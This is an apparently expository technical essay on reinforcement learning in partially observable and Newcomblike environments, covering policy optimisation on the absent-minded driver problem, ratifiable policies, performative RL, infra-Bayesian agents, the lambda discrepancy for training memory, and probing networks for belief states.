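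In the driver's problem, for example, RM+ starts at $p=1/2$, where continuing is better, and jumps to $p=1$. Exiting is much better there, so it jumps back to $p=0.2$. The next two values are 0.656 and 0.664, which are already close to 2/3, and RM+ doesn't require choosing a step size.

| Algorithm | Converged | Matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
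| Gradient descent, optimistic | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 71% |
| RM+ | 90% | 71% |
| Regret matching, predictive | 79% | 74% |
| RM+, predictive | 80% | 71% |

On a simulation problem with about 13,000 nodes, Gurobi took over four minutes to reach the value that RM+ reached in one second. On one with 4 million nodes, gradient descent took 45 minutes and RM+ took seven. If anything, the comparisons favour gradient descent and AMSGrad, because Tewolde and colleagues report gradient descent at the best of four step sizes and AMSGrad at the best of 27 settings.

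They also say that RM+ almost never reaches a lower value than the gradient methods. This claim fits the simulation and Battleship problems better than the random ones. In all six random problems in their main comparison, AMSGrad did at least as well as RM+, and in four it did slightly better.

On some of the random problems, too, slope-following methods clearly stopped short of the best policy. In one with about 42,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 before running out of time, while gradient descent reached 0.55 and RM+ 0.65. In another, Gurobi found 1.00 and RM+ stopped at 0.92. The slope-following methods all found the optimum on the small problems in the main comparison that Gurobi finished. That is encouraging, but one would expect them to do best on those problems.

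### What a learner climbs, and where it stops

All of these algorithms are given the whole decision tree, whereas a learning agent has only its own experience. Tewolde and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and POMDPs to future work, but the absentminded driver example already shows which kinds of learning should have trouble.

A policy-gradient learner tries actions, records the total reward that follows, and makes actions with better results slightly more likely. Over many trips it visits the exits in the proportions that gave 3/5 and 2/5, so its average adjustment follows the slope $4-6p$. It therefore improves the whole policy even though it adjusts one action at a time. With small enough steps, $p$ settles near 2/3.

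Q-learning does not. Suppose the driver explores with $p=2/3$. The table entry for exiting converges to 8/5, which is correct. Continuing from the first exit is really worth 2, but the table can't distinguish the second exit from the first and uses 8/5, its best value for "an exit". The entry for continuing becomes

$$\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac85+\tfrac25\cdot1=1.36.$$

So Q-learning learns to always exit, which earns 0, even though it explored with the best possible policy. If it explores with $p$ below 1/3, it learns to always continue and earns 1. Under the best policy, using the full reward that follows each action would correct the estimate, making both entries 8/5. But a learner that always switches completely to the better-looking action would still never settle, because no deterministic rule is an equilibrium here.

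Methods that follow the slope can stop wherever it is zero or points out of the permitted range. A driver who must pass two exits before turning off, and who starts by always exiting, never sees a reward and so has nothing to learn from. In the simulation example, if an agent behaves well less than about 2% of the time, doing so slightly more often lowers its reward. It ends up always behaving badly and earns 2, although it could have earned 2.43.

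Larger steps are not a reliable cure. Tewolde and colleagues give one function on which regret matching leaps over a poor local peak that traps gradient descent, and another, $16x^2(1-x)^2$, on which it leaps over the best point, $x=1/2$, and gets stuck at an end where the value is 0. They also give a family on which both kinds of method fail:

$$f(x)=\frac{(x^k-\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $k=50$, the best value is 8.1, at $x=1$. But the value falls as $x$ rises from 0 to about 0.955, so a learner that starts anywhere in that range ends at $x=0$, with a value of 0.1. A random start fails about 95% of the time. With a hundred random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%, but at $k=500$ it is only about 37%.

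## Whether the policy itself can be part of the state

In the absent-minded driver problem, the highway stays the same whatever the driver plans. In some other environments, the plan itself affects what happens because somebody predicts it. On the enlarging view, the modeller should add the policy to the state as one more missing variable. This is hard because a policy, unlike a remembered bit, is itself a function of the state.

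### A function among its own inputs

A policy is a function of the state, so defining a policy requires first fixing the set of possible states. If the state includes the policy, this definition is circular, because fixing the set of states requires first fixing the set of policies.

Adding the policy to the state creates more policies than the state can record. With two actions, three states allow $2^3=8$ deterministic policies. If each state must also record which policy the agent follows, there are $3\times8=24$ states. But 24 states allow $2^{24}$ policies, about 16.8 million, and the record can distinguish only eight. Enlarging the record again doesn't help, because the number of policies, $|A|^{|S|}$, is larger than $|S|$ whenever there are at least two actions. Cantor's theorem extends the result to infinite state sets.

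So a state space cannot contain a different state for every policy defined on it. The state can still include a description $\theta$ of the agent's current policy if the possible descriptions form a smaller set than the set of all policies, such as the possible weights of a network. A fixed rule outside the state then turns $\theta$ into actions.

Within a run, the agent takes its policy parameters $\theta$ as given, just like its position. Choosing $\theta$ is a separate, higher-level decision. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) build a learner that makes this decision in games, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, against opponents who are also learning. The state of the higher-level problem is both players' policy parameters from the last episode. The action is new parameters for the learner's own policy, and the reward is the return from playing the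 next episode with them.

In the simple matrix games, the learner sees all these parameters, and the opponents update their policies using only the current parameters, so the higher-level problem is an ordinary MDP. Against naive opponents, which treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment, the learner discovered a known extortion strategy. Under this strategy, the opponent does best by cooperating, but the extortioner gains more than the opponent does.

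The rule that picks the parameters is not part of the state, so this learner still has something to choose, unlike the closed system whose state contained the agent's whole program. But if an opponent could read that rule too, the same circularity would arise for the rule.

### Environments that react to the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, leave the state as it is and change the environment's definition. Their Newcomblike decision process has states, actions and a discount factor, like an MDP, but its transition probabilities and rewards take the policy as a further input:

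$$T(s,a,\pi),\qquad R(s,a,s',\pi).$$

The same action in the same state can therefore lead to different results under different policies. Both functions are defined even for actions that $\pi$ never takes, so they can be used to evaluate a single reckless turn by an otherwise careful driver.

Driving is their main example. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful days probably look better because there are fewer accidents. But if the manufacturer sells many cars that always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys then take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily experiment doesn't measure this effect of being known as careful, only the effect of the careful driving itself.

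### Newcomb's problem

The process takes its name from a problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box containing \$1,000. It may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's policy takes one box, and let the predictor fill the opaque box with that same probability. The two actions are worth

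$$Q(\text{one})=1{,}000{,}000\,p,\qquad Q(\text{both})=1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000,$$

while the policy as a whole is worth

$$V(p)=1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000(1-p).$$

| $p$ | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes looks better by 1,000 in every row, so a learner that compares action values lowers $p$. Each reduction of 0.01 lowers its expected earnings by 9,990, but the apparent advantage of taking both boxes stays at 1,000. If the learner keeps its values up to date, it therefore continues until $p=0$ and earns 1,000, even though the best policy is $p=1$.

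Policy-gradient learning also fails here, although it worked for the absent-minded driver. On average, it changes $p$ in the direction of $Q(\text{one})-Q(\text{both})=-1{,}000$, but the true slope of $V$ is $+999{,}000$. The difference of 1,000,000 comes from $p$'s effect on the contents of the box, which the standard formula omits. The formula omitted nothing in the driver's case because his plan affected his payoff only through the turns he took. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the policy-gradient theorem that accounts for the policy's effect on the environment.

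### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues describe where value-based learners can end up by using an idea from decision theory. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\;\Rightarrow\; a\in\arg\max_{a'}q_\pi(s,a').$$

Here $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, in an environment that reacts to $\pi$ throughout. In Newcomb's problem, only the policy of always taking both boxes is strongly ratifiable. The multiselves equilibria of forgetful agents satisfy a similar condition.

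In other problems, the test selects good policies, or good and bad ones together. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait there. The traveller gets a reward of 10 for avoiding him and 0 otherwise. If Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller, the only ratifiable policy is to choose a city by flipping a fair coin. This is also the best policy, with an expected reward of 5. In a coordination game against an opponent who uses the same policy, the agent gets a reward of 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 if their choices differ. There are three ratifiable policies: always choosing $a$, which earns 2; always choosing $b$, which earns 1; and choosing $a$ with probability 1/3, which earns 2/3 on average.

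The paper's main theorem is that if the policy of a learner meeting two conditions converges, it converges to one that is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The first condition is that the learner becomes greedy, meaning that the probability of choosing an action with the highest estimated value tends to 1. The second is that its estimates are accurate in the limit, meaning that if the policy converges to some $\pi$, the estimates converge to $q_\pi$. Table-based Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition when the environment's reaction is continuous in the policy, the learner never stops exploring, and its step sizes shrink suitably.

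If the learner stops exploring some actions, only a weaker result holds. The actions that the final policy takes must have equal values, but an action it never takes could be better. Every deterministic policy meets this weaker condition, including "always take one box". So a learner in Newcomb's problem might keep taking one box and getting the million because it never learns that the second box adds a thousand.

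Bell and colleagues also prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if transitions and rewards depend continuously on the policy. They consider continuity realistic because a predictor that cannot extract exact probabilities from an agent's code can still estimate them by sampling, and these estimates change gradually with the policy. Without continuity, such a policy may not exist. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if the traveller's probability of staying there is above 1/2, and to Aleppo otherwise. For any policy, one city is then certainly safe and the other certainly fatal, so a strongly ratifiable policy would have to choose the safe city every time. No policy can do this, because Death goes to whichever city the traveller always chooses.

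### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy may exist without any learner reaching it. An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner explores with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. It can't converge in Death in Damascus because it never mixes evenly between the two actions.

Softmax learners can mix, because they use the same exponential rule as Q-learning with a bonus for randomness. A temperature that falls over time controls how random they are. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They set the temperature after $n$ rounds to $n^{-\alpha}$ and ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each value of $\alpha$. The learners reliably found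 the mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough.

They also prove that slow cooling is not enough in the Repellor Problem, which has three actions in a cycle and whose only ratifiable policy mixes them equally. Near that policy, an action's reward rises about five times as fast with its own probability as with the probability of the next action in the cycle. If the learner slightly favours one action, that action gives more reward, so the learner favours it further. The theorem assumes endless exploration, the same step size for all actions, and a choice rule that becomes ever more sensitive to differences in value, as softmax does when the temperature falls to zero. Under these conditions, the probability that the learner's policy converges is 0.

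Their last example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probabilities as the agent. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and $-10$ for a loss. In simulations, softmax and $\varepsilon$-greedy learners kept moving between the three actions, and the $\varepsilon$-greedy learners' cycles grew longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these learners never converge, but have not proved it.

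Whether a failure to converge does any harm depends on the problem. In this game, wins and losses are equally likely, so a policy with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$ earns

$$-9(xy+yz+zx).$$

The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, and it earns $-3$. An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner with $\varepsilon=0.01$ nearly always plays its current favourite and draws, so it earns about $-0.09$ while it cycles. In Death in Damascus, the same learner nearly always goes where Death expects it and earns about 0.2, although it could have earned 5.

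Something similar can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an $\varepsilon$-greedy learner keeps plain averages, has settled on one box, and explores ever more rarely but never stops. When it explores by taking both boxes, it usually gets 1,001,000, because the predictor still expects it to take one. Eventually the average for taking both boxes overtakes the average for taking one, and the learner switches. If the predictor reads the new policy at once, the opaque box is then almost always empty. A single result of 1,000 cancels the lead built up over about a thousand exploratory tries, so the learner soon switches back. It can go on taking one box almost every time without its policy converging. A learner that starts by taking both boxes tends to keep doing so, because when it tries one box, it usually finds nothing inside.

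### Stable policies and optimal ones

A separate line of research has arrived at much the same distinction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies learners whose policy changes the environment's rewards and transitions. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it. One way to look for such a policy is to deploy a policy, find the best policy for the resulting environment as if that environment were fixed, deploy that one, and repeat. Mandal and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure with a regularising term converges to a stable policy under assumptions about how the environment reacts.

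In Newcomb's problem, plain retraining goes wrong in one step. If the agent takes one box 90% of the time, the predictor fills the opaque box 90% of the time. With that probability held fixed, the best policy is to always take both boxes. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and taking both is still the best response, so the policy is stable but earns only 1,000.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policy that earns the most reward once the environment has reacted to it. Their algorithm deploys slightly different policies, compares their rewards, and moves in the better direction. In Newcomb's problem, even a crude comparison would favour one-boxing more often, since one-boxing with probability $p=0.5$ earns 500,500 on average and $p=0.6$ earns 600,400. They prove that the algorithm gets close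 to the optimum in polynomial time, provided that the environment reacts smoothly, the agent visits every state often enough, and a bonus for random behaviour outweighs the environment's sensitivity to the policy. Because the optimum is defined by reward plus bonus, a large bonus can shift it away from the policy that earns the most reward.

A stable policy may not exist if the environment reacts abruptly, as with the version of Death that switches cities at 1/2. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) lets the learner draw a policy at random before each episode, and the environment reacts to the policy drawn. Suppose the traveller stays in Damascus with probability 0.5 in half of the episodes and 0.501 in the other half. Death goes to Aleppo in the first case and Damascus in the second, and the traveller earns 4.995 on average. Any fixed policy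 would average 5 across those same two environments, so the mixture is within 0.005 of being stable.

With more than one state, this works only partly. Mandal proves that a simple algorithm always reaches local stability, in which alternatives are judged only on the states that the deployed policies visit. But in some problems, every mixture of policies leaves a gap that a different policy could exploit by visiting other states. To get close to stability against all alternatives, Mandal needs a limit on how much the transition probabilities can vary with the policy.

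An agent can also learn a value function that takes the policy as an input. In *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) train a function $V(s,\theta)$ that estimates the return from state $s$ under the policy with parameters $\theta$. In their experiments, they could use this function to find new policies that did better than any seen in training. Large networks have too many weights to use easily as input, so *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) replaces the weights with a fingerprint, which is a record of what the policy does in a small set of learned probing states. For the corridor robot, the probing states could be the junction with each setting of the bit, and the fingerprint would record which way the robot turns in each.

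Bell and colleagues suggest that such functions could in principle avoid the failures of action values, because they can represent $V(p)$ itself. Neither paper's experiments were about predictors, though. The agent would also have to try enough different policies to learn how the predictor reacts.

### When a record of past behaviour is enough

Someone who prefers ordinary MDPs can object that a predictor needs a source of information. If that source is a record of the agent's past actions, the modeller can add the record to the state and leave the policy out.

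For many predictors this is right. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box exactly when the agent took one box in the previous round. The last action then serves as the state. Taking one box costs 1,000 now and brings 1,000,000 in the next round, so it is better whenever

$$1{,}000{,}000\,\gamma>1{,}000,$$

or $\gamma>0.001$. Q-learning will discover this if the learner sees its last action. A learner without that record finds the box full equally often whichever action it takes now, so both boxes look better by 1,000 and it ends up with 1,000 a round.

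The problem is also ordinary if the predictor foresees the agent's actual choice with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. At 90% accuracy, taking one box has an expected value of 900,000 and taking both has an expected value of 101,000, so the usual action values favour one box. Bell and colleagues accept that an MDP can model this version. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an experiment of this general kind, with 50 runs of 10,000 rounds. A SARSA learner adapted its behaviour to the predictor's accuracy, except near 0.75, where it chose at random. The paper's payoffs presumably made the two options worth about the same at that accuracy.

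The objection fails when a change of policy can change the reward before any recorded action has changed. For example, if a manufacturer updates the software in its cars, drivers who read about the update can react before the first updated car reaches the road, rather than relying on a record of last year's behaviour. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that Newcomb's problem is simple to implement for an agent whose source code others can copy. A predictor with a copy can run the program on the decision in question, so it doesn't need a history.

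Adding the parameters $\theta$ to the state makes even this problem Markov, but it doesn't give the right answer. For any given $\theta$, the chance that the box is full is fixed, so the best action in every state is to take both boxes. But an agent that always takes both boxes finds the opaque box empty. It would collect 1,001,000 only in states where $\theta$ encodes a different policy, and it never reaches those states.

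The agent must instead choose $p$ itself, and it then receives $V(p)$. This is an ordinary one-step problem with its optimum at $p=1$. So the enlarging view can be kept if the predictor reads only $p$, not how the agent came to choose it, and if the agent can stick to its choice once it faces the boxes.

### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes environments that go further than Newcomblike processes. These extended environments can run a copy of the agent on any history, including one that the real agent would never produce.

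This gives a stronger reply to the objection. Two agents could both always choose action $a$, even though the second would choose $b$ if it ever found that it had just chosen $b$. Since neither ever chooses $b$, they behave identically in every ordinary environment, and no record of their behaviour there, however long, would distinguish them. But an extended environment can simulate what each agent would do after choosing $b$, and reward only the first agent. Rewinding an ordinary environment would not have the same effect, because the agent would remember the first attempt.

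In their Tempting Button environment, a button appears in a quarter of the rounds. Pushing it earns 1, and ignoring it costs 1. In rounds without a button, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment instead asks a copy what it would do if there were a button, and the agent loses 1 if the copy would push it and gains 1 if not. An agent that pushes with probability $q$ earns on average

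$$\tfrac14(2q-1)+\tfrac34(1-2q)=\tfrac12-q.$$

So it should never push, though each push looks like a gain of 2. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps with five random seeds:

| Algorithm | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | $-0.449$ |
| DQN | $-0.467$ |
| A2C | $-0.498$ |
| PPO | $-0.242$ |
| Always push | $-0.5$ |
| Never push | $0.5$ |

PPO's score corresponds, by the formula, to pushing about 74% of the time, and the other three agents' scores correspond to about 95% or more. All four agents learned to take the visible reward.

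Alexander and colleagues also propose a simple modification called the reality check. Before acting, the agent checks whether it would have taken the actions in its history. If not, it repeats its first action from then on. In a real run the check always succeeds, so the modified agent behaves exactly like the original in ordinary environments.

The reality check significantly improved both DQN and PPO in a version of CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, that also penalises the agent for acting differently from a copy whose past rewards were all zero. The algorithms ran for 10,000 episodes with ten seeds. Both also improved significantly when the copy instead had half the agent's learning rate.

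This modification probably does not make an agent more reflective. Once the copy's history contains an action it would not have taken, the copy freezes, and the real agent only has to learn to repeat one action. The agent can therefore predict the copy easily without understanding it. The modification would change nothing in the Tempting Button environment, because the copy's past actions there are the agent's real ones and only the latest observation is invented.

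### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be partly wrong, as they would be if the world contained predictors as complex as the agent. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI averages over all its hypotheses, but an infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some possibilities without probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It then judges a policy by how well it does in the worst of those possibilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first reinforcement learning implementation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

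Their agent stores a set $\Psi$ of evaluators. Each consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a weight $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and it values a policy with return $f$ at $\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b$. The agent compares a grid of policies, including random ones, and picks

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{(\lambda\mu,b)\in\Psi(\pi)}\bigl(\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b\bigr).$$

Because $\Psi$ can depend on $\pi$, the agent can take account of a predictor's reaction. After an observation, the agent adds the expected value of the ruled-out possibilities to the offset $b$, whereas an ordinary Bayesian discards those possibilities. For example, if a fair coin lands tails and heads would have been worth 4, $b$ rises by 2, and a rescaling step follows. Keeping this value is meant to ensure that the plan that looked best at the start still looks best later.

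For Newcomb's problem, they put 10 in the opaque box if the predictor expects one box, and always put 1 in the transparent one. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ expects one box with probability $(2\alpha-1)p+(1-\alpha)$, so a policy earns

$$10\bigl[(2\alpha-1)p+1-\alpha\bigr]+(1-p).$$

The slope in $p$ is $20\alpha-11$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and taking both is better when it is below. The simulated agent switched at 0.55 and earned the best possible reward both above and below it.

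This is weak evidence about learning, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. They acknowledge that there was nothing to learn, and there was also no worst case to guard against. Any planner that compared whole policies with this formula would have made the same choices, so the test supports choosing at the level of policies more than it supports infra-Bayesianism. They also compare the agent with classical decision theories here only by argument. They say that a causal decision theorist would take both boxes, and they accept that an evidential one would take one box.

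Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also finds the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game, including random policies where the problem requires them. Their remaining tests involve uncertainty but no predictor. In one, the first arm of a slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change at every step, and an adversary may choose them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it at least 0.4 a round on average. It can miss out on at most 0.3 a round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that pulls the first arm. However, the Bayesian agents it was compared with were each certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

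The trap bandit is a better test. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a chance of a 1,000 loss. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. "Greedy" agents take the action with the highest expected value. Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts as if it were true. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

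| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
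| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. That equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times at 0.4 a pull, so the agent apparently almost never risked the better arm.

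Each of these problems has a single state and a few possible outcomes. None requires the agent to learn how a predictor reacts to its policy, which ordinary action values fail to capture in Newcomb's problem.

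## Whether trained agents build the state they lack

Most of the memories described so far have update rules written by a person, but in practice designers often let the agent learn the rule during training. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes two common substitutes for the missing state. One is to give the agent its last few observations, as DQN does. The other is a recurrent neural network, which updates a list of numbers at every step and has to learn what to keep in it.

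A large enough recurrent network could learn to hold an information state. But training usually optimizes only for higher returns and more accurate value estimates, so whether the network learns one has to be tested experimentally.

### Two estimates that should agree

An agent cannot check its memory against the environment state because it never observes that state. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to use the agent's own value estimates to detect missing information.

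Two basic methods estimate the value of an observation under a fixed policy. The Monte Carlo method waits until the end of each run and averages the returns that followed the observation. One-step temporal difference learning adds the next reward to the discounted value of the next observation. Only temporal difference learning relies on the Bellman equation, and therefore on the Markov property.

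As shown earlier, the Bellman equation can fail for the corridor robot without memory. If the robot turns left with probability $q$ at the junction, the Monte Carlo estimate after a left signal is $q$, but the one-step estimate is 1/2, the value of "corridor". Any gap between the two arises because "corridor" omits the signal, which affects the expected return.

A setting called $\lambda$ blends the methods. TD($\lambda$) averages estimates that use one, two, three or more real rewards before they fall back on a stored value, and the estimate with $n$ real rewards gets weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$. At $\lambda=0$ this is the one-step method, and at $\lambda=1$ it is Monte Carlo. If the robot takes $T$ actions from the signal to the turn, including the turn itself, its estimate after a left signal is

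$$V_\lambda=\tfrac12+\lambda^{T-1}\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

For a robot that always turns left after ten actions, this gives 0.5 at $\lambda=0$, about 0.69 at $\lambda=0.9$, and 1 at $\lambda=1$.

Allen and colleagues call the difference between the estimates for two values of $\lambda$ the lambda discrepancy. One version is the root mean square over the observations and actions that the agent meets:

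$$\Lambda=\sqrt{\mathbb E\bigl[(Q_{\lambda_1}(o,a)-Q_{\lambda_2}(o,a))^2\bigr]}.$$

In an MDP, $\Lambda$ is zero for every policy, because all the estimates solve the same Bellman equation. The paper also proves that if any policy in a POMDP produces a discrepancy, almost every policy does. In the corridor, one exception is a robot that tosses a fair coin at the junction. It is right half the time after either signal, so both estimates are 1/2 and the discrepancy is zero. Any bias in the coin makes it nonzero.

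### Where the test goes wrong

In the Parity Check environment, the test fails for every policy. The agent sees two colours, one after the other, and must then go up if they belong to the same family (red with pink, blue with cyan) and down if they don't. Neither colour alone indicates the right direction, so both methods give a memoryless agent an expected return of 0 after every observation, even though it needs a memory.

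The remedy is to give the agent one bit of memory with a random update rule. Such a rule usually treats the colours unevenly, which breaks the symmetry. Allen and colleagues found that almost any random rule produced a discrepancy. They think environments like this one are rare.

The test can also detect that the agent lacks information it doesn't need. Suppose the corridor robot has its bit and always turns the right way, the corridor has two cells, and $\gamma=0.9$. "Corridor" is worth 0.81 in the first cell and 0.9 in the second. Under the paper's weighting, which counts earlier visits slightly more, the Monte Carlo estimate averages these to about 0.85. The one-step estimate is 0.81, because it treats reaching the junction as a matter of chance at every step. The estimates differ because the robot's bit does not record the distance to the junction. A memory trained to remove this discrepancy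 would have to store the distance as well as the signal.

### Training a memory to remove the discrepancy

Allen and colleagues first used the discrepancy to train memories in small textbook POMDPs, where they could calculate it exactly. They generated random policies, picked the one with the largest discrepancy, and adjusted a memory rule to reduce it. A new policy trained with this memory generally earned more reward than one trained without memory. The method also worked in Parity Check, where memoryless learning had done no better than acting at random.

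For larger problems, they used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, with a recurrent network as memory. They added a second value network with a different $\lambda$ and penalised the squared difference between the two networks' estimates. This penalty is part of the value loss, and the part of the network that picks actions is still trained with PPO's usual loss. This makes sense because the corridor robot could otherwise remove the discrepancy by choosing at random instead of remembering the signal.

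The four test problems were Battleship, a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, in which the agent has noisy sensors and must remember which rocks it has already sampled. PacMan has roughly $5^{400}$ states, not counting the arrangements of food. Over 30 runs, the agent with the penalty significantly outperformed both ordinary recurrent PPO and PPO without memory on all four problems. In the larger RockSample problem, the other two agents quickly learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that.

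The gain does not seem to come from the second value network alone. The search over settings included agents with two value networks and no penalty, and these never performed best. The best values of $\lambda$ were far apart, close to 0 or 1. This may be because the term $\lambda^{T-1}$ in the corridor formula is tiny for a long corridor unless $\lambda$ is very near 1. The theorems, however, are about converged estimates, and a learner's estimates have not converged, so the evidence for the method on large problems comes from the experiments.

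Ordinary recurrent PPO also had a network that could remember. In these four problems, then, having room for the missing state and a reward for using it was not enough for the agent to build a good one. (On the small textbook problems it was enough, because both recurrent agents were already close to optimal.)

### Holding a signal and going to fetch it

A recurrent agent can also perform poorly because of its settings. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, compared a carefully tuned recurrent agent with more specialised methods, and the recurrent agent did better in 18 of 21 environments. Before that, researchers had often treated recurrent agents as the weak option.

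Even a well-tuned agent faces two difficulties that are easy to confuse, memory and credit assignment. In the original corridor, the robot sees the signal without having to do anything, then has to remember it until the junction. Only its last action affects the reward, so once it can remember the signal, it can easily learn which way to turn. If the robot instead has to make a detour into a side room to see the signal, it must also learn that the detour at the start led to the reward at the end, which is the problem of credit assignment.

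In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) built T-mazes of both kinds to vary the two lengths separately. They compared recurrent networks with transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps earlier observations in its input and can access any of them directly. Transformers learned tasks that required remembering an observation from 1,500 steps earlier, but they were no better than recurrent networks at long-term credit assignment.

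Over such distances, a bit stored in a recurrent network is at risk in the same way as the letter in the notebook. Even if the network flipped the bit only once every 1,000 steps on average, it would be right only about 52% of the time at the end. A transformer avoids this because it can look back at earlier observations instead of rewriting the bit at every step. But looking back doesn't help an agent that never went to the side room. The robot with the notebook had a similar problem when it had no reason to start writing.

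The distinction also makes the RockSample result harder to interpret. An agent that leaves at once may have failed to remember its sensor readings of the rocks, or it may never have learned that checking them leads to more reward later. Allen's penalty could have helped with either problem.

### Finding a belief inside a network

A higher return shows that a memory is useful, but not what it contains. To find out, researchers train a probe, a second and usually much simpler model, to predict a hidden variable from the numbers in the network. Allen and colleagues did this with PacMan, reconstructing from the agent's memory which dots it had already eaten. In the example they show, the reconstruction was more accurate for the agent trained with the discrepancy penalty.

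The belief state is the more ambitious target. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, the 2022 paper that wrote the T-maze as a POMDP, studied networks that were not trained to represent beliefs. It measured the mutual information between a network's memory and the correct belief, which is how much one reveals about the other. As the networks learned to estimate values, their memories revealed more about the belief over variables that mattered for acting well and less about the belief over other variables. Agents whose networks reached higher mutual information also earned more reward.

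In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for beliefs in transformers trained only to predict the next symbol. The symbols came from hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. At each step, a hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol. Anyone who knows the process can use Bayes' rule to calculate the belief after each sequence of symbols. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and for one of their processes the possible beliefs form a fractal.

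The probe was linear, meaning it could only add up the network's internal numbers with fixed weights. Its output reproduced the fractal. In another process, the belief was spread over several layers of the network, so a probe of only the last layer missed part of it. The network was learning to predict the next symbol, but its representation also held information about later ones.

This is strong evidence that training on prediction can produce something like a belief state, at least for small processes whose structure the experimenters know. It does not show that an agent uses such a state, because these transformers had no actions to choose.

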